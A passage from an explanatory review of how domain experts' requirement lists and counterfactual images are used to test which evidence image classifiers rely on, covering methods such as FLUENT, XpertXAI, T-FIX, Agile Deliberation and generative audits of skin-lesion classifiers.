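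They then generated pictures that contained forbidden features but no ox. When a generated picture contained only a palm tree, a cart or a person, a real ox picture got a higher "ox" score in more than 98% of comparisons. When the generated pictures contained all three, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five classes for over half of them. An engineer who tests forbidden features one at a time could easily miss the effect of combining them.

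### FLUENT: choosing the rule that fits best

Experts often identify a species by a combination of features, some present and some absent. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) introduced FLUENT, a method that uses such rules to explain a classifier's outputs, in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*. They describe the rules as expert-authored and report only automatic tests, with no human study. These are their rules for three groups of bees:

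| Group | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bumble bee | Fuzzy body | Dense hair on the hind legs |
| Green metallic sweat bee | Green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs |
| Hairy leg bee | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs | |

Rules can also include alternatives. In a second test, which used artificial images with invented classes, each rule required one feature from each of two pairs.

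An absent feature here differs from a forbidden one. The lack of dense hair is evidence for a bumble bee, so a good classifier should respond when hair appears. A cactus is forbidden because it should not affect the classifier's output.

To explain an image, FLUENT takes the classifier's output, or label, together with the outputs of separate concept predictors, which report whether each feature is present. All of these can be wrong, so the method weights them by their measured error rates. The score of rule $r$ for image $x$ is

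$$w(r,x) = \Pr(\hat{\ell} \mid \ell(r)) \sum_{\mathbf{c}\,\models\, r}\ \prod_{i \in r} \Pr(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i)$$

The first factor is how often the classifier gives the label $\hat{\ell}$ to images whose true class is the rule's class $\ell(r)$. The sum covers every combination $\mathbf{c}$ of the rule's features that satisfies the rule. For each feature, the product multiplies how often its state $c_i$ (present or absent) occurs by how often the predictor reports $\hat{c}_i$ when that state is true. FLUENT divides each rule's score by the total for all the rules and selects the rule with the largest share.

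For example, suppose the classifier's output is "bumble bee" and the predictors report a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. The classifier gives this label to 90% of bumble bees and 20% of hairy leg bees. The fuzz predictor reports fuzz on 90% of fuzzy bees. The hair predictor reports hair on 80% of bees that have it and 10% of those that don't. If each feature is present in half of all bees, the scores are:

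| Rule | Label | Fuzzy body | Dense hair | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumble bee | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 36% |
| Hairy leg bee | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 64% |

The sweat bee rule scores almost zero, so FLUENT would select the hairy leg rule to explain an image that the classifier labeled a bumble bee.

The selected rule can't be the classifier's reason in such a case. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the rule interprets the predicted evidence and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its label. One weak classifier was right for 39.0% of the artificial images, while the selected rule's class was right for 85.3%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 46% of the images. Even when they agree, the classifier may have used something else, such as the flower under the bee.

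On the bee photographs, the selected rule was 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks tested. One network was 99.7% accurate, but its selected rules were right only 85.8% of the time. FLUENT had given those rules an average share of 0.967. The scoring can also favour shorter rules, because each feature in a rule multiplies its score by a number below 1.

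The bee results are probably not a good guide to new photographs. The researchers estimated the classifier's error rates from a set that included all 600 test images. Also, nobody checked which features were visible in each photograph, so every sweat bee counted as carrying pollen.

Engineers could still use the rules to test the classifier by editing images. The rules for bumble bees and hairy leg bees differ only in the hair on the hind legs. If an engineer removes that hair from an image and the output stays "hairy leg bee", the classifier isn't following the rule. FLUENT blacks out parts of an image, but only to find the patch that most affects a concept predictor's output and show users where the feature is.

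### XpertXAI: building the list into the classifier

Developers can also train a new classifier that must base its decisions on the concepts in the experts' list. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the image for each concept, and a second model chooses the class from those scores alone. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays.

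A consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the concepts for six classes, including lung cancer, pneumonia and healthy. The final list had 17 concepts, five of them for lung cancer: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung), adenopathy (abnormal lymph nodes) and irregular lung tissue. Software labelled all 35,893 X-rays in the dataset by searching the written radiology reports for matching phrases, skipping negative mentions such as "no nodule". This meant nobody had to mark the concepts on the images. The researchers used 80% of the X-rays for training.

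XpertXAI shows its two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation. Rafferty and colleagues compared it with three heatmap methods (LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM) and two other approaches, CXR-LLaVA and XCBs. CXR-LLaVA is a language model that writes reports on X-rays, and XCBs are bottleneck models that learn their concepts without experts. A radiologist rated the explanations of 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The researchers also measured how well the methods that use words recovered the concepts in the written reports.

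| Method | Precision | Recall | Radiologist's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | – | – | Mostly 0 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | Fairly good on healthy X-rays, often low on cancer |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | Often 2 or 3 on cancer, less reliable on healthy X-rays |
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 3 on all healthy X-rays and most with cancer |

Precision is the share of an explanation's concepts that are in the report, and recall is the share of the report's concepts that are in the explanation. The heatmap methods also differed in which pixels they highlighted as important, and often missed the areas that radiologists had marked on another 921 X-rays. CXR-LLaVA was sensitive to wording, and often described signs of disease in healthy lungs when the question implied cancer.

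XpertXAI also classified the X-rays better than an ordinary network, with a precision of 0.832 against 0.555 and a recall of 0.892 against 0.731. The paper's headline F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are harder to trust because the ordinary network's F1 of 0.740 is higher than both its precision and its recall. That is impossible if the researchers averaged all three measures over the classes in the same way.

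The comparison favoured XpertXAI in several ways. The researchers scored explanations against the radiologist's own list, which only XpertXAI had learned to predict. They counted five concepts per image for XCBs but only two for XpertXAI, which makes low precision more likely for XCBs. The heatmaps explained a different classifier. Only one radiologist gave ratings, apparently the same one who supplied the list, and who could be expected to find explanations in their own vocabulary relevant.

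The ratings also measure plausibility, and the bottleneck doesn't guarantee that a concept score depends on the concept it names. Although the second model has no direct access to a chest drain in the image, the first model does. If drains are common in X-rays of collapsed lungs, the first model could learn to score "absent lung markings" highly whenever a drain is present. The radiologist would then read a sensible explanation for an output that depends on a shortcut. A doctor can overrule a concept score while using the system, but only if she notices that it is wrong. Each concept on the list therefore still needs testing, for example by removing a nodule from an image and checking whether the "nodule" score falls.

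### T-FIX: grading what a language model writes

Experts can write criteria for explanations as well as for classifiers. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft criteria for seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis or finding safe places to cut in an image of gallbladder surgery. Ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology then corrected the drafts. Another language model splits an explanation into claims and scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0 against the criteria. The explanation's score is the average. New explanations can be scored without consulting the experts again.

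T-FIX measures whether a written explanation mentions what an expert would mention. A language model could call a bird a woodpecker because of a cactus in the image and then write about the bird's barred back, and that claim would get full marks on T-FIX. Havaldar and colleagues distinguish alignment with experts from faithfulness, and they found little or no correlation between alignment and accuracy in most cases.

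### Using the same list again

If the ornithologist has listed head markings as required and the classifier turns out to ignore them, nobody can quietly decide that the markings never mattered. She can still change her mind, but she has to revise the list openly.

The list also helps experts see what evidence the classifier misses. A heatmap with a bright patch on the woodpecker's back looks fine, but it doesn't show that the head should have mattered too. People found the Angus and Hereford gaps only because someone had thought to look for those breeds.

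Most of the experts' work is done once the list exists, so developers can repeat the tests on every new version of the classifier. Dreyer and colleagues tested three versions of the melanoma classifier: the original, one without 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output, which they had removed because they matched forbidden items, and one that they had retrained. For the retraining, they took out images with rulers, plasters or red skin and pasted such features onto other images at random, so that the features no longer predicted the class.

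Both repairs raised accuracy on clean images, but only retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three forbidden features. The researchers tested this by adding rulers, plasters or a reddish tint to clean test images. With the tint, the version without the 40 neurons still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on lesions that were not melanoma.

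## What expert-written requirement lists leave out

Tests based on the ornithologist's three-item list would not reveal that a classifier relies on a photographer's watermark. Asking more people or showing them more images can fill some gaps in a list, but not all.

### Artefacts that no expert has met

Domain experts know their subject, but many shortcuts come from how images are made or stored. Few radiologists would think to list the padding around a lung scan, yet Wong and colleagues found that their trial models used it. Similarly, Dreyer and colleagues added palm trees to the forbidden items for "ox" only after seeing them in the images.

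Asking more experts helps only if they overlook different things. Suppose each expert has a 0.3 probability of naming a certain artefact. If three experts answer independently, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.7³, or about 0.34. If instead either all three name it or none does, the probability stays at 0.7.

The truth is probably in between. Perhaps 40% of artefacts are fairly familiar in the profession, and each expert names each of these with probability 0.75, while nobody names the other 60%. Each expert would still name 30% of artefacts on average.

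| Experts asked | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if 60% are unknown to everyone | All miss it, if they share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it may help to ask people with different jobs. Adding a fourth dermatologist with the same blind spot would leave the last column at 0.70, while adding a clinic photographer who independently names the artefact with probability 0.3 would reduce it to 0.49.

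Another response is to suggest items to experts, as Scalpel-HS does, because recognising a problem is easier than thinking of it. Work on text provides some evidence for this. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine industry practitioners who used language models at work to try a tool in which a language model suggests criteria for grading another model's outputs. Eight were pleased to find that the suggestions matched the criteria they wanted, and one said the tool helped with writer's block.

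A list of candidates helps only if it includes the artefact. To use invented figures again, if a prepared list contains the artefact half the time, and an expert ticks it with probability 0.9 when it is listed, she misses it with an overall probability of 0.40. That is nearly as good as three independent experts without a list. But people may accept suggestions too easily. Shankar and colleagues saw participants leave the suggested type of test unchanged even when it made no sense, although the tool rarely made such suggestions.

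### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Experts can recognise things that they can't describe. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from an 18-month study of a Norwegian team whose model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The team began by asking experts to state their requirements for explanations, meaning what the system should show its users, but the experts couldn't. The study doesn't cover requirements for the classifier's evidence.

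The team assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of the model's inner workings, from methods such as Grad-CAM and SHAP. Several developers later said they had wanted such explanations themselves and assumed the clinicians did too. When the team asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed, even when shown mock-ups. One described her own assessments as holistic and based on gut feeling.

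The developers then showed three clinicians the model's predictions without any explanation, always after the clinicians had decided on an infant's treatment. For the second infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

The developers also watched the clinicians work. In one case, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and her two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second snippet, pointing and making suggestive noises, and after the third replay both colleagues agreed with her, although nobody had said what the sign was.

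This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video. The clinicians used it to find the parts the model rated as risky, watched them again and compared the prediction with their own judgement. For the third infant, the predicted risk rose in the last 30 seconds, where the clinicians noticed a clenched fist. They explained that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

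The clinicians used the graph even when they disagreed with the model. The model gave the eighth infant a 76% risk, while they thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to watch the child more closely. Hanne said she would be accountable for the decision, and the graph let her judge each prediction using her own expertise.

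The study covers nine infants and three clinicians at one hospital. Two of its authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system is sold. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only once a child is one to two years old, so their agreement with the model does not show that either was right.

The graph shows when the predicted risk rose but not what in the video caused it. The clinicians noticed the clenched fist, but the model may have responded to something else, such as a change in the light. Sporsem and colleagues warn that users can project their own reasoning onto a system.

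Still, the clinicians easily named the fist once they saw a few seconds of video. Some professions also have an established vocabulary for what they look for, such as dermatologists' ABCDE rule. Requirement lists probably work best in such fields. In other fields, an interviewer should at least show experts some images while asking what matters.

What experts want from explanations can also change over time. In *It Is a Moving Process*, Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) worked with 16 clinicians who treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, to study how their uses for explanations change over the course of a patient's care. These uses depend on the stage of care and the patient's condition, so a list from a single interview may not suit later stages.

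### How experts explain images to each other

Experts who explain an image tend to point while they talk. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, interviewed experts on birds and X-rays. To identify a Bell's vireo, one birder circled parts of the photograph and described each one. He said the bill was slightly thicker than a warbler's and explained how the bird differed from a gray vireo, the species he thought people would most easily confuse it with. A radiologist drew a line where the aorta's edge would normally run and marked what was probably an enlarged lymph node.

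A heatmap and a written list each capture only part of this.

| What the birder conveyed | Heatmap | Written list |
|---|---|---|
| The area around the eye matters | Yes | Only if the item names the place |
| The eye ring is faint and broken | No | Yes, if the expert writes down the detail |
| A gray vireo lacks the greenish tint | No | Only if the expert thinks of the comparison |

Pazzani and colleagues also asked 21 expert bird watchers to rate explanations on a seven-point scale. Labelled arrows like those in guidebooks had a median rating of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for whether the expert would recommend them, while Grad-CAM heatmaps had medians of 3 and 2. But the heatmaps showed which parts of the image a network had used, so the experts may have objected to the network's evidence as well as to the format.

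A second experiment avoided this problem by using heatmaps that the researchers drew by hand to mark the same features as the arrows. In it, 336 undergraduates, none of them expert bird watchers, learned to distinguish three pairs of similar species. Students who saw labelled arrows needed significantly fewer attempts to get nine out of ten photographs right. Those who saw heatmaps did no better than those who were only told the correct answer. The labels therefore seem to have helped, at least for learning to identify birds. The experiment did not test whether people can spot a classifier that uses the wrong evidence.

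The researchers also trained two networks on the same data, with different random starting weights. According to the heatmaps, each network used only one of the two marks bird watchers use to distinguish the species. Pazzani and colleagues argue that users should see both marks, because users care more about telling the birds apart than about how one network works. Showing both makes sense for a student, but someone checking the classifier's evidence wouldn't see that the network ignores one of the marks.

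To help check what evidence a classifier uses, experts could draw labelled arrows on a few images of each class and say which other class each feature helps to rule out. This takes longer than writing a list, but an engineer would then know which part of the image to edit, what property to change and which two classes to compare.

### When a word and a measurement differ

A doctor may be sure that high blood pressure matters for heart problems but much less sure what number counts as "high". *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) gives this as an example of a mismatch between expert knowledge and a model. Requirement lists for images are full of similarly imprecise words, such as "large", "irregular" and "faint".

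In an invented example, a radiologist requires a classifier to use large nodules. Of 90 X-rays with a nodule, 30 show one wider than 20 mm. Erasing the nodule changes the output for 24 of these 30 but for only 3 of the other 60. The output therefore changes for 80% of the X-rays that count if "large" means wider than 20 mm, but for only 30% if it includes all 90 nodules. An engineer who requires a change in at least half of those X-rays would pass the classifier under the first definition and fail it under the second.

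Two people can also mean different things by the same sentence. In Shankar and colleagues' study, participants graded software that extracts names from tweets, and all of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the software to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hashtag symbol. Both got the same code, which only checked for the symbol. Its results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

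The best reply is to have the expert check the measurement as well as the words. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe earlier work in which a radiologist wrote rules with words such as "large", while software derived its own rules and thresholds from the data. An expert then compared the two sets and accepted or rejected the software's version. The engineer could similarly show the radiologist nodules just above and just below the threshold and ask whether she would call them large. If she is unsure, the engineer can report the result for several thresholds.

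### Criteria change once people see examples

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". Five of the nine practitioners wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had wanted every name the software extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing the output, they decided most would do.

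This may have been a sensible correction, or they may have lowered their standards to fit the software. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same problem. Domain experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing a language model's outputs. Afterwards, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some earlier themes became less common. The paper does not establish how much their criteria had really changed and how much they were reacting to those particular outputs.

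An ornithologist might see a photograph of a female woodpecker and add to her list that females of this species have no red cap. That corrects an omission, but if she decides that cacti are acceptable evidence because so many of the photographs contain one, she is fitting the list to the dataset.

*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) uses examples to help people define a visual concept. A person starts with a name, such as "healthy food". A language model suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the person decides whether each belongs. The software then looks for images that are borderline for one reason at a time, such as salads with creamy sauce. The person labels them and can explain her answers, and the language model drafts several new definitions. The software keeps the draft whose classifier has the highest F1 score (a combined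 measure of precision and recall) on all the images she has labelled so far.

Nine people with no professional experience in content moderation took part in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes. Each used Agile Deliberation for one concept and searched for borderline images by hand for the other. The second concept was "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After working on a definition for about 45 minutes, participants labelled 200 test images, and the researchers compared these labels with the classifiers' outputs.

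| Concept and method | F1 with the starting description | F1 after automatic expansion | F1 after the person's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation raised F1 by 11 points for "paid to play" and 10 for "healthy food". Searching by hand raised it by 8 points for "paid to play" and lowered it by 3 for "healthy food". All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation. It made the classifiers more precise, but they missed more of the images that participants wanted to include, with recall falling by 17 and 15 points.

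Nine people are too few to establish a three-point difference between the methods for "paid to play". The participants also supplied the test labels after revising their definitions, so the scores measure how well a classifier matched a person's final view, not whether that view was better than the first one. And they were defining a class, not listing the evidence a classifier should use to recognise it.

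Borderline images could still help experts revise a requirement list, but they are hard to find by hand. People who searched by hand tried an average of 7.3 queries and often looked for only one kind of difficult image, such as healthy food served with fried food. Wang and colleagues also observed five professional content moderators, who found the search slow and often frustrating. They had asked language models for search queries, but the suggested queries often didn't cover images that were cropped, blurred or partly hidden. A developer who asks a language model for candidate shortcuts may have the same problem, because many shortcuts come from how people crop and process images.

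### Experts disagree

The results for "healthy food" also show how much people can differ over a short description. On average, participants in the Agile Deliberation group agreed with the starting classifier on 33% of the images it called healthy food, compared with 73% for the other group.

"Healthy food" is an unusually vague term, and these people were not domain experts, but trained experts also disagree. The cerebral palsy clinicians disagreed about the same video, and the art and design experts in Dadras and colleagues' study did not fully agree on which regions mattered.

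Discussion can resolve some of this, as it did for the three clinicians, but it is harder to know whether the two who changed their minds had learned to see the sign or had deferred to a confident colleague. Experts should therefore write their lists separately before they discuss them, which also makes them more likely to notice different artefacts.

Experts don't need to agree on every requirement. If two dermatologists accept red skin as evidence and a third would forbid it, the engineer can first test whether redness changes the classifier's output. If it doesn't, the dermatologists don't need to settle the disagreement for that classifier. If it does, they have a specific result to discuss and may find that they were thinking of different clinics.

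### Valid evidence that the profession does not know

A classifier may find a real sign of disease that no doctor has described. Kovalerchuk and colleagues compare this to Kepler's laws, which described how planets move before physicists could explain why. They call a model "explainable" if an expert understands what it says and how to apply it. They call it "explained" only if the expert also accepts it based on knowledge from outside the dataset. An expert could understand that a classifier uses a certain pattern of blood vessels without knowing why that pattern indicates disease.

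In medical imaging, for example, a panel that reviewed counterfactual images from a tool called StylEx found associations that its members had not expected. A developer who forbade a classifier from using any evidence missing from the experts' list would reject such associations without examining them.

A developer who accepted every predictive feature missing from the experts' list would also accept shortcuts. Testing a feature on images from other hospitals can help to tell a shortcut from a real sign of disease. For example, a mark left by one hospital's scanner will probably stop predicting the disease elsewhere. But chest drains would pass this test because doctors in many hospitals use them, so experts still have to ask where a feature comes from and whether it would be present in patients who still need a diagnosis.

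### Revising the list in rounds

Revising a list in rounds lets experts learn from images, but it also gives them more chances to excuse whatever the classifier does. To limit this, they could write a first version from memory, then revise it after looking at images from the dataset, including borderline ones, without seeing the classifier's outputs or explanations. The engineer would save both versions before running any tests. If the experts later add an item because of the test results, the engineer can mark it as a late addition and test it on new images.

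If each class needed the 45 minutes that Wang and colleagues allowed for one concept, each expert would need seven and a half hours for a classifier with ten classes. It would make sense to start with the classes where mistakes do the most harm.

It is safer to treat even a carefully revised list as a set of tests than as a complete specification. Shankar and colleagues compare their criteria to the tests that software developers write to gain confidence in their code. Few developers would assume that a program has no bugs because it passes its tests. Similarly, an engineer can report that removing cacti or rulers hardly ever changed the output, but she cannot conclude that the classifier uses only valid evidence. If someone later discovers that it relies on a watermark, she can add the watermark to the list.

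## Experts name what the explanations show

In the explanations-first approach, experts describe the evidence they see in explanations. Heatmaps are of limited use for moles, because a mole's darkness, number of colours and pattern all occupy the same pixels. A change in lighting affects the whole picture, so there is no particular area for a heatmap to highlight.

A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered to change the classifier's output. If the "woodpecker" and "other bird" versions of a photograph differ only in a cactus, an ornithologist can see that without knowing anything about machine learning.

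### Training a generator to alter images

Someone can make a counterfactual image with photo-editing software, but they have to know what to change. A generator, a second neural network that takes an image and returns an altered version, can learn what to change. During training, software passes each altered image to the classifier and adjusts the generator to bring the classifier's output closer to the target output. The classifier stays fixed. After training, an expert looks at the altered images and describes what is different.

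DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit classifiers of skin lesions. They adapted an existing method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The classifier $f$ gives each image a number from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). The generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and a target $c$, which is one of ten ranges of output, such as 0 to 0.1 or 0.9 to 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

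$$L_G = \lambda_{f} L_{f} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec} + \lambda_{GAN} L_{GAN}$$

The first penalty is for missing the target output:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(t(c)\,\|\,f(G(x,c))\big)\right]$$

Here $t(c)$ is the middle of the target range, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and targets, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the target is 0.95, the penalty is about 0.33 when the output for an altered image is 0.60, and about 0.02 when it is 0.90.

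The second penalty is for losing the original image:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - G(x,c_x)\|_1 + \|x - G(G(x,c),c_x)\|_1\right]$$

In this formula, $c_x$ is the range that contains the classifier's output for $x$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the differences between pixels. The generator should return an image unchanged when the target is the image's current output, and it should recover the original when it alters an image and then alters it back.

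The third penalty is for looking fake:

$$L_{GAN} = -\mathbb{E}\left[D(G(x,c))\right]$$

$D$ is the discriminator, another network that learns to tell real images from generated ones and gives higher scores to images that look real. A generator trained against a discriminator is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

The weights affect what experts see. DeGrave and colleagues set $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_{GAN}$ to 1. They lowered the weight on the reconstruction penalty step by step from 100, the original method's value, to 3, where the alterations became large enough for people to notice.

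They also changed the discriminator. In the original method, it compared altered images with real images that the classifier had given the same output. If most woodpecker photographs had a blue sky, a generator trained that way might paint the sky blue to match them, even if the classifier ignored the sky. The new discriminator compares altered images with real images of any kind, so training does less to encourage changes that don't affect the classifier's output.

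### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

The team audited five classifiers, two of which were apps that anyone could download.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic, with a later version approved in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Not published |
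| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Not published |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller, retrained version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

The researchers used images of melanomas and of harmless lesions that look like them. Of these, 20,260 were dermoscopic and 889 were clinical, meaning taken with ordinary cameras. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. They also tested the classifiers on 282 images that could not have been in any classifier's training data, and none was satisfactorily accurate.

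Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the counterfactual images. Both were among the study's authors. For each lesion, they saw two altered versions side by side, one the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Comparing two altered versions is more reliable than comparing one with the original, because any distortion the generator adds to every image appears in both.

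Before this, the dermatologists had rejected images with visible artefacts, and software had removed pairs whose outputs were on the same side of the classifier's threshold. A lesion stayed in the study only if its images passed for all five classifiers. The researchers used the 92 clinical images that passed and 100 dermoscopic ones, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The results therefore describe lesions that every generator could alter convincingly, and may not hold for others.

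The dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the version more likely to be a melanoma, then recorded which features differed and in which direction. They typed the first 100 descriptions in their own words. The team then grouped similar phrases, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became a single option. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from these options or type something new. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

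To describe the whole dataset, the researchers calculated how often each feature appeared in the notes:

$$\bar{s}_{c,a,d} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|E|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{e \in E} s_{e,c,a,d,i}$$

Here $s_{e,c,a,d,i}$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ noted, for classifier $c$ and image $i$, that feature $a$ differed in direction $d$, and 0 otherwise. $I$ is the set of images and $E$ is the set of dermatologists. A feature received an overall direction only if one direction was more than twice as common as the other.

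For example, two dermatologists who each view 100 pairs have 200 opportunities to mention hair. If they record more hair in the benign version 70 times and in the malignant version 20 times, the scores are 0.35 and 0.10, and hair counts as a sign of "benign" for that classifier. But the average doesn't show whether the dermatologists agreed. A score of 0.35 could mean that both noted more hair in the benign version of 35 pairs, or that one noted it in 70 pairs and the other in none.

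A journal published the peer-reviewed version in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

### What the skin classifiers relied on

The classifiers used several signs that dermatologists also use, along with features of the surrounding skin and the lighting.

| Feature | Effect on the output | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
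| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied between classifiers | Debatable |
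| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Debatable |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Worrying |
| Pinker image | Direction varied between classifiers | Almost certainly undesirable |

Darker lesions were the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted them in more than half of the pairs. On clinical images, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether the generator had changed the person's skin tone or the lighting, because both make skin look darker in a photograph. Either would be concerning. Cameras often reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin, so even a classifier that responds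 only to lighting may treat people with dark skin differently.

Whether a classifier should use the debatable features is a medical question. Brown spots can indicate age or past exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline includes them. Hair can suggest where on the body the lesion is. Some dermatologists might accept such clues, though perhaps not after learning that brown spots made some classifiers favour "malignant" and others "benign".

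On both kinds of image, the dermatologists agreed most closely with Scanoma about which version looked malignant. Scanoma used evidence that experts recognise, but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately. ModelDerm disagreed with the dermatologists on dermoscopic images more often than expected by chance. Its training data included no such images, and it was the classifier that treated a darker lesion as a sign of "benign".

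The researchers also looked at individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons. It classified another as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

To check the findings, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with an ordinary formula instead of a generator, then ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign outputs from DeepDerm and more malignant outputs from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This supports the notes on colour and shows that "pinker skin" was a change to the whole image, like a different white balance on a camera. The researchers couldn't test most of the other features this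 way because no reliable tool could, for example, remove a pigment network without changing anything else.

The colour test also showed that how often experts mention a feature is a poor measure of how much it affects a classifier's output. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but shifting the colour affected DeepDerm most, lowering its output by up to 0.17. Experts may mention a feature often because it is relevant to many images, because the generator can change it easily or because people notice it easily.

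Still, this was a far more thorough check than most classifiers had received. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that several teams had published one to three heatmaps each for their COVID-19 classifiers.

### StylEx changes one feature at a time

A benign and a malignant version of the same lesion may differ in colour, hair and texture all at once, and the most striking change can distract from the others. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a generator called StylEx that separates such changes. They applied it to eight classification tasks:

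- photographs of the outside of the eye: cataract, poorly controlled blood sugar and low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood)
- fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye: sex, smoking and high blood pressure
- chest X-rays: any abnormality, and whether the patient was Black

StylEx represents an image as a long list of numbers, called coordinates, from which it can rebuild the image. It is trained to rebuild the image accurately and to preserve the classifier's output, so the coordinates have to include whatever the classifier responds to. Ideally, each coordinate controls one visible feature, such as the width of a blood vessel.

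The software then raises and lowers one coordinate at a time by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, rebuilds the image and records the classifier's new output. It ranks coordinate $j$ by the share of a class's images in which the output changes by more than 0.15:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{number of images where } |f(x_i^{(j)}) - f(x_i)| > 0.15}{\text{number of images}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the rebuilt image and $x_i^{(j)}$ is the same image with coordinate $j$ changed. The software discards coordinates that push the output up in some images and down in others. Suppose one coordinate moves the output by 0.20 in 40 of 100 photographs, and another moves it by 0.10 in all 100. The first scores 40% and the second scores zero, so experts would never see a feature with a small effect on every image.

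The software makes pictures and animations with more or less of each top-ranked feature. People can look at a few examples and work out what is changing, without needing to count anything.

### A panel explains the features

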